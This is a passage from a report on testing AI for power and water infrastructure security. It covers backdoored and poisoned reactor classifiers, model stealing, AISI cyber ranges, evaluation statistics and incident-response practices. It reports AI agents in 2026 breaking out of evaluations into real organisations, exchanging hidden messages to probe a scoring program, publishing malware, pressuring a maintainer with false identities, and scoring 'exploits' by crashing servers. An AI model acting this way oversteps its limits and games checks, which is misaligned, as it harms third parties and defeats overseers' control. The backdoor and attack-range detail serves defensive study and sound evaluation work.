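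A similar attack on the 12-class model aimed to make it report a feedwater pump trip whenever the trigger appeared. The model did so on 3.6% of triggered samples before the attack and 98.4% after it. The researchers then retrained the whole model on clean data, which reduced the rate to 6.4%. Accuracy on clean data was about 80% both before the attack and after the retraining.

The figures are less useful for the more dangerous version, in which the trigger makes the 12-class model report normal operation. Spirito and colleagues report that the original model already gave that answer for 88.86% of triggered samples, and for the same share after retraining. If so, the trigger worked without a backdoor and retraining barely weakened the attack. But the original model scored only 63.56% on a mixture of clean and triggered data, which is impossible if it scored 82% on the clean part and 89% on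 the triggered part. A triggered score of about 9% would fit much better, so 88.86% may be a misprint. The researchers wrote that the identical figures before and after retraining needed more checking.

They recommend continuous retraining because it can remove a backdoor. But in the poisoning experiments on water plants, each round of retraining gave the attacker another chance to poison the model, so the advice makes sense only if someone has verified the new data. A utility that retrains a suspect model also can't easily confirm that the backdoor is gone, because it doesn't know the trigger.

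Another defence checks the readings instead of the model. The researchers trained an autoencoder on clean reactor data to flag triggered readings. In the harder of two published tests, it caught every triggered sample and classified 95.64% of all samples correctly. Since half the samples were clean, it must have wrongly flagged almost 9% of the clean ones. At one reading a minute, that rate would produce about 125 false alarms a day.

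Even this result is optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds by eye from a graph of the errors on both clean and triggered data, and plant operators would not have that graph for an unknown trigger. The researchers used 0.3 for one trigger and 0.75 for another.

A third method needs only the model, so it would suit a platform like Mjölnir. It looks for unusual averages and ranges in the weights of the model's last layer. In repeated runs, a simple classifier using these values distinguished tampered models from clean ones with 84% to 100% accuracy. The researchers found the perfect scores suspicious, and they tested the method on only one type of neural network.

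### Poisoned and stolen models

The evidence on poisoning is more limited. In 2022, Spirito and colleagues added copies of training records with the labels reversed, choosing the records that would do the most damage. As they added more, a nearest-neighbour model became less accurate on test data. They also attacked a linear model, but it was a poor baseline because it had reached only 72% accuracy on its original training data. In 2023 they began work on a subtler method that targets chosen samples without needing a trigger. They had generated the poisoned examples but not yet trained a model on them when they published.

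To steal a model, the researchers gave some of the original data and the model's answers to a program that designs neural networks, which then built a copy. Across four models, the copies agreed with the originals on 78.3% to 97.4% of images that the copies had not trained on. The attack took about six lines of code. However, the models classified handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, not reactor data, so these percentages are weak evidence of how easily someone could copy a nuclear plant's model.

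The tests on language models were also only loosely related to power plants. Spirito and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete the beginning of a web address 12,000 times, then ranked the results by signs that the model had memorised them. Of the top 50 addresses, 42 worked. The researchers had planned to build a deceptive nuclear chatbot and test attacks on it, but they had not finished it, and they left prompt injection tests for later.

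Nearly all these figures describe a model's answers, not how a plant responded to them. For the 2022 report, the Idaho researchers connected a real PLC to the reactor simulator and had it control a feedwater valve. A laboratory could use this setup to feed false readings to the classifier, let its answer influence the controller and watch the simulated water level. This would help show whether anything acts on the wrong answer and whether the protection holds, the third and fourth steps towards an outage.

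This kind of testing may soon matter outside nuclear plants, because grid hardware is also starting to use AI. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, modern relays, which detect faults on power lines, are gaining AI features that automate certain controls. The laboratory has started an effort called TAIGR to get utilities, suppliers, regulators and researchers to work together on the risks.

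### Testing combinations with Stormbreaker

Language models are harder to compare than reactor classifiers because their results depend so much on how they are set up and used. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists six factors that affect the result: the model, the system instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on skills, the tools and the environment. A conventional benchmark varies only the model, because it gives different models the same fixed tasks.

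Stormbreaker users can vary one or more of the six in a controlled experiment. The department calls this configuration transfer. Suppose the water company wants an agent that can find a PLC whose program an intruder has changed. It tests two models with two sets of tools on two simulated networks, running each of the eight combinations 100 times. The success rates below are invented.

| Tools | Network | Model A | Model B |
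|---|---|---|---|
| General command line | 3 controllers | 60% | 40% |
| General command line | 30 controllers | 40% | 20% |
| Command line and protocol decoder | 3 controllers | 70% | 90% |
| Command line and protocol decoder | 30 controllers | 50% | 80% |

A benchmark that used only the command line would show model A ahead by 20 points on either network. With the decoder, which translates industrial network traffic into readable commands, model B leads by 20 points on the small network and 30 on the large one. Every score is lower on the larger network, but network size doesn't change which model leads. Averaging all the results gives 55% for A and 57.5% for B, which hides B's large advantage with the decoder, the fact the company most needs.

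Changing one thing at a time would also have misled the company. Suppose it starts with model A, the command line and the small network, where the success rate is 60%. Switching to model B lowers the rate to 40%, so the company keeps A. Adding the decoder to A raises the rate to 70%, so it keeps the decoder. It never tries B with the decoder, which would have succeeded 90% of the time.

The number of runs matters as well. For two models with success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, each tested $n$ times, the standard error of the difference is

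$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

In the first row of the table, 100 runs per model give a standard error of about 7 points, so a 20-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten runs per model, the standard error would be about 22 points, which is larger than the lead.

Testing every combination soon takes a large number of runs. Two options for each of the department's six factors make 64 combinations, or 6,400 runs at 100 each. Three options make 729 combinations and 72,900 runs. Users will have to leave most combinations out, and they can't assume that an untested one would behave like similar ones that were tested. A sensible starting point is the tools and network that the plant will use.

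The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes one candidate for such a test, a system that uses language models to help utilities detect cyber threats and locate their source. The system belongs to the AI-FORTS programme, which is also the contact for Stormbreaker. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, Sandia is developing emulated testbeds, which imitate real equipment in software, under the same programme. It is not publicly known whether anyone has tested the detection system with Stormbreaker.

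### Making the task harder until the model fails

Stormbreaker's other approach is limit discovery, in which users make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This can distinguish between agents that would score the same on a fixed test. For example, two agents might both find the altered PLC every time on a network of three controllers but perform differently on a larger one.

The limit depends on the success rate required. For example, an agent might succeed in 98% of runs with 5 controllers, 90% with 10, 60% with 20 and 10% with 40. A company that needs at least 90% would set the limit at 10 controllers, while a researcher who defines the limit as a 50% success rate would place it between 20 and 40.

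The Department of Energy says operators can use Stormbreaker to study defensive and offensive uses of AI, which call for different limits. A defender needs the agent to work nearly every time, while an attacker who can try again may need only one success. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the failures don't alert anyone. The network of 40 controllers is therefore far beyond this agent's limit as a defender, but a patient attacker using a similar agent might succeed against it.

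Testers can also make a scenario harder in more than one way. Adding controllers tests how well the agent searches, while removing half the log entries tests how it copes with missing evidence. An agent might do well at one and badly at the other. The department has not said in its announcement which kinds of difficulty Stormbreaker can vary, or how closely its environments resemble a working substation or plant. Until it publishes those details and some results, a utility can't tell whether a limit found in Stormbreaker would apply to its own network.

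## What do simulated plants show about AI as an attacker, and is such testing safe?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the kind of results that Stormbreaker still lacks. It has AI agents attack a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. Within about a month in spring 2026, the best agent went from failing this test to finishing it. That summer, agents in other tests got into real organisations' computers, which raised a serious question about whether such testing is safe.

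### The Cooling Tower range

Cooling Tower is a cyber range built around a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The AI agent starts with a foothold in the network. Part of the range is ordinary office IT, so if the agent gets stuck there, the test doesn't show what it can do with industrial equipment.

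AISI counts how many steps an agent completes and how many attempts reach the end. It also caps the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, that each attempt can use. The cap was 100 million in the tests in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was still improving when it reached the cap, so it might have got further with a higher one.

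AISI ran the same models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with no industrial equipment. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for that attack. The table combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Models | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Released up to February 2026 | None finished; best average 16 steps | None finished; best average 1.4 steps |
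| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts finished | None finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts finished | None finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 attempts finished | 3 of 10 attempts finished |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training. The jump in the last row came from a later checkpoint of the same model, so a laboratory that tests a model once, before release, may soon have an outdated result.

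It would be easy to misread the April failure as evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment. AISI warned against this, because the model had got stuck in the IT part. The probability of finishing the range is a product:

$$P(\text{finish})=P(\text{IT})\times P(\text{OT}\mid\text{IT})$$

Here $P(\text{IT})$ is the chance of getting through the office part, and $P(\text{OT}\mid\text{IT})$ is the chance of then completing the industrial part. If $P(\text{IT})$ is close to zero, the test provides almost no information about $P(\text{OT}\mid\text{IT})$. The May result is more informative because three of ten attempts finished, so at least 30% of those that got through the office part also completed the industrial part. If only five got through the office part, the share was 60%. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the model could complete the industrial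 part.

### How far the result carries

The May result supports the narrow claim that an AI agent that already has access to a small, undefended industrial network can sometimes complete a whole attack on it without human help. It was the first such result published for Cooling Tower.

The range was easier to attack than a defended plant. It had no active defenders, and an attack that set off alarms scored as well as a quiet one. At a real utility, the first clumsy attempt to log in to a controller might alert an engineer. A simulated plant may also lack protection like the water company's float switch.

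Contests offer some evidence about AI's industrial security skills. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that ranked in the top ten during a 48-hour industrial security competition run by Dragos. The contest covered skills such as analysing malicious programs and searching recorded network traffic. These skills help both attackers and defenders, but having them doesn't mean someone can take over a plant. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent.

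Sceptics point out, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions but weaker evidence about plants, because GPT-5.5 had not finished Cooling Tower and public models come with safeguards that testers usually switch off.

### A harder range, but not a plant

No Cooling Tower results seem to be public for the strongest models of late 2026. But on 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no industrial equipment, but it partly addresses the objection that AISI's ranges are too weakly defended.

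The US security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network keeps corporate, management and research accounts in separate groups, protects its internal traffic and runs automated protection on its computers. Its designers deliberately left a route into The Last Ones, but not into this network. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research section.

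OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

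AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage that appears in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all have helped them. But several conditions made the task easier than it should have been:

- A router error gave the agents access to internal services that they should have had to work for.
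- AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't run well in the simulation.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching for the attack or responding to it.

The models are therefore at least as skilled as the results show, but their chance of success against a company that watches its network could be lower than the results suggest. Similarly, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves, but he doesn't take the test as evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

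Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April because of office IT, but the Astra models have since got through much better defended office IT. A utility like the water company should therefore no longer count on its office network to stop an agent, though it is still unclear how well the newest models would handle the controllers behind that network.

### Lessons for separating IT from OT

This makes the boundary between the office and the plant more important. TXOne Networks traced 96% of the OT incidents it counted in 2025 to compromised IT systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. TXOne sells industrial security, so its figure deserves some caution, but Cooling Tower simulates the same route.

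A range can help a standards committee because its engineers can change the boundary while keeping everything else the same. For example, they could run the same agent, with the same budget and starting point, against three versions of the water company. In the first, the office and pump house share a server. In the second, a firewall permits only the traffic that the level database needs. In the third, a data diode lets readings out and nothing in. If the agent reached the PLC in 6 of 20 runs with the shared server, 4 of 20 with the firewall and none of 20 with the diode, the committee would have reason to look closely at the diode and to doubt that this firewall adds much.

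The agent's starting point also needs to vary. An agent that begins with a contractor's login to the pump house has already passed the office boundary, so a diode in front of the office would not stop it. AISI plans two starting positions for the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. An industrial range needs a third, inside the control network, to show how much damage an agent can do once network separation has failed.

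A committee could also use attack times to set a maximum response time. If the water company reviews its security alerts once every working day, an agent that needs 42.6 hours will probably still be attacking when someone looks, but one that needs 15.4 hours could start on Friday evening and finish long before Monday. The committee should expect to revise the limit, since the median attack time fell by almost two-thirds between two versions of one company's model.

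Advice for offices doesn't always suit plants. The NCSC tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but plants take longer to patch. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller argues that owners who can't patch within three days should concentrate on reducing internet exposure, because that is the one timeline they control. Miller's advice seems sound for exposed devices such as the controllers that attackers chose in July 2026, but it helps less against an intruder who arrives through the office network.

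ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that NSA guidance of October 2026 tells operators of national security and defence systems to assume that an adversary may already be inside, and to keep checking users, devices and communications. Cooling Tower also starts with an intruder inside, so it would be suitable for testing which of those checks slow an agent down.

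### Tests that reached real organisations

An agent that can cross a simulated boundary may also cross a real one. This happened in several laboratories in 2026, with different causes.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

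In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, the test machines had a live internet connection, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The case suggests that making instructions clearer is not enough to solve the problem, since these were clear but inaccurate.

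AISI also had an incident, in tests that began on 25 July. It had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions outside the test, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. OpenAI said that two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

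The 10 runs out of 122 show that agents can cause trouble outside a test even when a careful government laboratory runs it. The conditions were unusually permissive, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

There are more such cases. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. The named victims include Australia's Medicare portal but no power or water utility.

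A realistic industrial testbed uses the same makes of controller as working utilities, and some utilities leave those controllers exposed to the internet. If the testbed were also connected to the internet, an agent that had just learned to change a test pump's limits would be able to reach real pumps.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. NIST took part through CAISSI, its centre for evaluating advanced AI. The agencies use "super intelligence" for what this report calls "AI", as a presidential order of September 2026 required.

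The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table follows the summary in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, with some details from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, use machines once, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway |
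| Prepare | 2. Get people and the organisation ready | Hold drills, work with outside auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's limits and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside them |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
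| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Keep the model, its environment and tamper-resistant logs |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies, then replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
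| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal reporting duties, then volunteer details of AI incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies tell laboratories to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption is new in official guidance, and the July cases seem to justify it. A strict gateway would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches, because someone would have had to list the outside addresses the agents could reach. It would also have ruled out AISI's open internet access. The agents' secret messages at OpenAI are harder to prevent, because a gateway to the outside doesn't control traffic between machines inside the test.

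The practices also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. One of the agencies' examples is moving physical equipment without authorisation.

If a laboratory asks an agent to open a valve on its test water tower and the agent instead opens one at a working utility, that is a control incident. If the gateway blocks the agent just as it tries to log in to the utility, it is a near-miss. But if the agent opens the utility's valve because an outsider hid instructions in a maintenance report, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the definition doesn't apply.

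This distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but it is of little use in the first hour. The utility sees an open valve in both cases, and someone has to shut it before anyone knows why it opened. A laboratory therefore needs one shutdown procedure for both cases.

The TechRadar article makes the stronger criticism that the practices offer little guidance for victims. Hugging Face was not training or evaluating an agent when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The practices list the model, its supporting software, the computer and the network as things laboratories should monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. A victim's own logs are often the best evidence, because the agent didn't write them. At a plant, that would mean using a machine the agent can't reach to record every changed setting.

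NIST may fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to revise its general incident response guide to cover attacks on AI systems, and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction.

### Isolation against realism

The safest range has no connection to anything outside it. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so its router error only made the result harder to interpret. Anthropic's error connected the agents to real companies. Engineers will keep making such mistakes, and isolation is valuable mainly because it confines these mistakes to the laboratory.

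Isolation removes some of the help real attackers have. The Monterrey intruder's AI could read suppliers' manuals for the utility's control software, but an agent in a sealed range can't search for them. Testers can put copies of manuals and common tools inside the range, but they have to guess what an attacker would look for. Cloud services are harder to copy, and AISI acknowledges that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises, like Zero Energy, is unusual today.

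Much of the realism that matters in a simulated plant needs no internet connection. Engineers can add real controllers, human defenders and a penalty for every alarm. The SANS Institute built an exercise network for a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre with nearly 70 pieces of physical industrial equipment and 100 virtual machines. Digital actions on the network had physical effects, and the equipment does not need a connection to a live utility.

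Industrial testbeds should therefore have no outside connection by default. Researchers can answer the most useful questions without one, including whether an agent can cross from the office to the controllers, whether staff notice, and whether the interlock holds. Testing the water company's cloud link is an exception. For that, the laboratory could run its own copy of the supplier's server or, if that is impossible, allow a connection to one agreed address and have a person watch it.

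A testbed with real pumps and dosing chemicals isn't completely safe, even in a closed building. An agent that does what it was asked could still burst a pipe or injure a technician, so the testbed also needs independent interlocks.

The isolation needs testing as well. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using advanced models to look for badly configured settings in the institute's own research platform. This is a sensible use of the skill that makes the agents dangerous, but the checking agent could itself escape. The October practices allow AI to attack a laboratory's controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. If a testbed is linked to a working plant, human testers should test the isolation first.

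All this takes time. OpenAI paused a large training run while it put new safety and security requirements in place, and restarted it on 28 August. Teams running small university testbeds could lose months to similar work, and some will be tempted to skip it.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The US government already has a place for sensitive tests. According to a NIST presentation (2026), the centre now called CAISI leads a task force on the national security risks of AI, with members including the NSA, the Department of Energy and CISA. The 2023 version of the TEST AI Act would have added a classified testbed if one was needed.

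Secrecy makes the most sense for a specific flaw that nobody has fixed. If an agent discovers how to disable a common make of controller, a full report would help attackers immediately, while utilities might need months to schedule the update. Secrecy also helps keep the test valid, because developers who can see the exact tasks can train a model to pass them, deliberately or not. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed programme that uses data hidden from developers for evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov.

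But a classified result is a poor basis for a public standard, because other laboratories can't repeat the test and a water company with no security-cleared staff can't learn from it. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Classified results can go into a formal report, but they can't be shared in that wider exchange.

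Secrecy about what models can do also loses its value quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Utilities will then face attackers whose access to these models no supplier can cut off, and utilities that learned of the capability only at that point would have no time left to prepare.

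Partial disclosure works reasonably well for software flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular is informing the responsible parties and leaves out technical details because some flaws may remain in systems that people use. An industrial testbed could similarly publish the agent's starting access, budget, number of attempts and success rate, along with the defences in place, and give the commands and affected device models only to suppliers and operators until they have had time to act.

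Incidents need faster disclosure than test scores, because the victims may not know about them. The TechRadar article reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If an agent changed a water company's pump limits, the company could not wait that long to find out. Under the practices, laboratories should notify affected parties, but testbed operators who work with utilities should agree with them in advance on a deadline measured in hours.

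METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR was right to disclose this. Such a review can protect secrets, but it also gives the company a say in what readers learn about its own model. A testbed that supports a public standard could instead let the developer ask for specific technical details to be removed, without giving it power over the scores or the decision to publish.

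## When can a testbed's measurement be trusted?

Keeping the developer away from the scores protects them from interference, but a badly designed test gives misleading scores even in honest hands. Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI agent changed the water company's pump limits in 30% of attempts. Before a standards committee relies on that figure, it should ask for four things:

- Repeatability: the same laboratory gets about the same figure when it runs the test again.
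- Reproducibility: another laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, gets about the same figure by following the written method.
- Construct validity: the figure reflects the property it is named after, here skill at attacking controllers.
- Transfer: the attack would work about as often at a real waterworks.

A result can be repeatable and reproducible and still be wrong. Two flow meters that both read 10% too high will agree perfectly.

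### Getting the same figure twice

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may reach the controller in one run and fail in the next, but its success rate should stay stable. A laboratory can check this by running two batches of tests a week apart and resetting everything in between. With 50 runs in each batch and a true rate of 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a gap of 14 points would not be unusual. A gap of 30 points suggests that something changed between the batches. For example, someone may have forgotten to reset a machine, or the supplier may have updated the model.

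Resetting a testbed properly is harder than it sounds. Bitzki, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *NetSecBed*, warn that even minor differences in software versions, timing, settings and background traffic can significantly change what a network testbed records. Their own testbed puts every attack and every target in a separate container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. Each run has a warm-up, an attack and a cool-down, and leaves behind a folder with the network traffic, the response times and the settings. They define an experiment as

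$$E=(C,P,B,I,R)$$

where $C$ is the scenario, $P$ the attack's parameters, $B$ the normal background activity, $I$ the instruments and $R$ the plan for repetition. For the water company, $P$ might include the agent's time limit and $B$ the operators' ordinary traffic. A second laboratory has to guess at anything the first one leaves out.

To check reproducibility, several laboratories can test the same model with the same written method. If three of them report scores of 28%, 32% and 36% from 50 runs each and a fourth reports 62%, they need to compare their settings line by line. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a real mismatch in settings. NIST staff ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for models to fix, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The documentation did not give a clear preferred setting, so the staff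 discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts, which record what a model did in each run.

### How much ten runs can show

In the spring tests on Cooling Tower, the best model finished 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Three or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

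Suppliers will be more interested in zero. If an agent fails all ten attempts to get past a product, the highest true rate $p$ that a one-sided 95% bound allows is given by

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

So ten failed attacks cannot rule out a product that lets through a quarter of them. The bound falls slowly as the runs increase.

| Runs, all without a success | Highest true rate still allowed |
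|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. Twelve successes in 12 runs, as in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

For an interval of plus or minus 10 points, the usual approximation gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.1^2}\approx 96\quad\text{when } p=0.5$$

The interval is widest when the true rate is 50%, so a tester who doesn't know the rate should plan for that. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. That model's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 96 such runs would cost about $16,000 and take two months on a single range. On a physical plant, someone also has to refill the tanks between runs.

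Having few runs also makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose an agent gets past an old firewall in 3 of 10 runs and past a new one in none of 10. If the two firewalls were equally good and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would be against the old firewall about one time in ten by chance. A committee should want stronger evidence before it requires every utility to buy the new one.

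All these figures assume independent runs and account only for random error. If a misconfigured router helps the agent in every run, 96 runs will give a precise estimate of a success rate that is too high.

### One scenario or many

A precise success rate on one scenario may be a poor predictor of success on another. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators need to calculate uncertainty differently for each.

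For a testbed with $m$ scenarios and $k$ runs of each, the squared standard errors are roughly

$$\text{fixed set: }\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}\qquad\qquad\text{wider population: }\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same scenario, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the true success rates of different scenarios. More runs per scenario shrink only the terms containing $k$, so the laboratory has to build more scenarios to reduce $\sigma_b^2/m$.

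Suppose an agent attacks ten simulated waterworks ten times each, and succeeds every time at five of them and never at the others. Its success rate on these ten is 50%, with almost no uncertainty, since another round would very probably give the same result. But the test gives only as much evidence about other waterworks as five successes in ten independent trials, so the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 19% to 81%. An analyst who treated the 100 runs as independent would report 40% to 60%, which is too wide for the ten waterworks tested and much too narrow for others. If all 100 runs had been on one waterworks, the analyst could not estimate $\sigma_b^2$.

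NIST tested its methods on results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of them about infrastructure. On a set of difficult science questions, it found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. It recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This method gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. A range designer who labels a scenario "hard" could easily be wrong in the same way.

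No formula can correct for a poor choice of scenarios. Generalizing to a wider population of scenarios assumes that the tested ones are a random sample of it. But laboratories usually build the scenarios they have equipment for, and there is no list of all possible attacks on waterworks to sample from. A laboratory can still define a family of scenarios by the number and make of controllers, the agent's starting point and its goal, then draw combinations at random and limit its claims to that family.

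### Does the score match its name?

One way to check construct validity is to test something that lacks the property being measured. Random anomaly detectors got excellent point-adjusted scores, so those scores can't be a good measure of detection. Another way is to change the test and see whether the score responds as it should. If a score reflects skill with controllers, it should rise when the agent gets the controller's manual and stay the same when the testers rename the office computers.

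Reading the transcripts is a third way to check a measurement, and it exposed a problem in one of NIST's own tests. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the NIST centre now called CAISI, reviewed old transcripts from CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can exploit a particular known software flaw. Some models had ignored the flaw and crashed the server by overloading it. The scoring program counted this as success in at least 4.8% of the transcripts. At the water company, a test of "taking control of the pump" that counts any stopped pump would have the same fault, because an agent could pass by crashing the PLC. Taking control of the pump and crashing the PLC are both harmful, but they call for different defences.

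*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2, NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on this question for technical staff who test language models and agents. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to be public. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot meet every objective, so a laboratory with a physical plant would have to add its own rules for resetting equipment and calibrating sensors.

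In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough as an objective and urged NIST to include reliability. A utility can't tell from an agent's average accuracy how to compensate for its misses. Suppose two agents each identify 90% of altered controllers. One misses controllers unpredictably, while the other always misses those of one make and catches all the others. Running the first agent twice may be enough to catch most of its misses. For the second, the utility can have a person check the make it misses.

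### Test data the model has already seen

A model trained on the test data may score well by memorizing the answers. This risk is especially high with industrial datasets. SWaT's recordings have been widely used for years, so a supplier can tune a detector on the same attacks that a buyer will use to evaluate it.

Testers can look for memorised answers by altering details that shouldn't matter. In a simulated waterworks, they might rename the sensors, resize the tanks and move the attack to a different pump. If the score then drops sharply, the model had probably memorised the original test. Testing on data that no developer has seen is more dependable.

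In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme built on this idea. Someone gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them all on the hidden data and scores them with the same metrics. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. The evaluation period starts in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

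The first three subjects are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test infrastructure security. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it launched with results from a single model, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets. The road map is more promising for utilities, because NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified operational data. A water company could then contribute recordings of real faults and intrusions that it would never publish. A test using those recordings would suit an anomaly detector, which only has to read data, but not an attacking agent, which needs a plant that responds.

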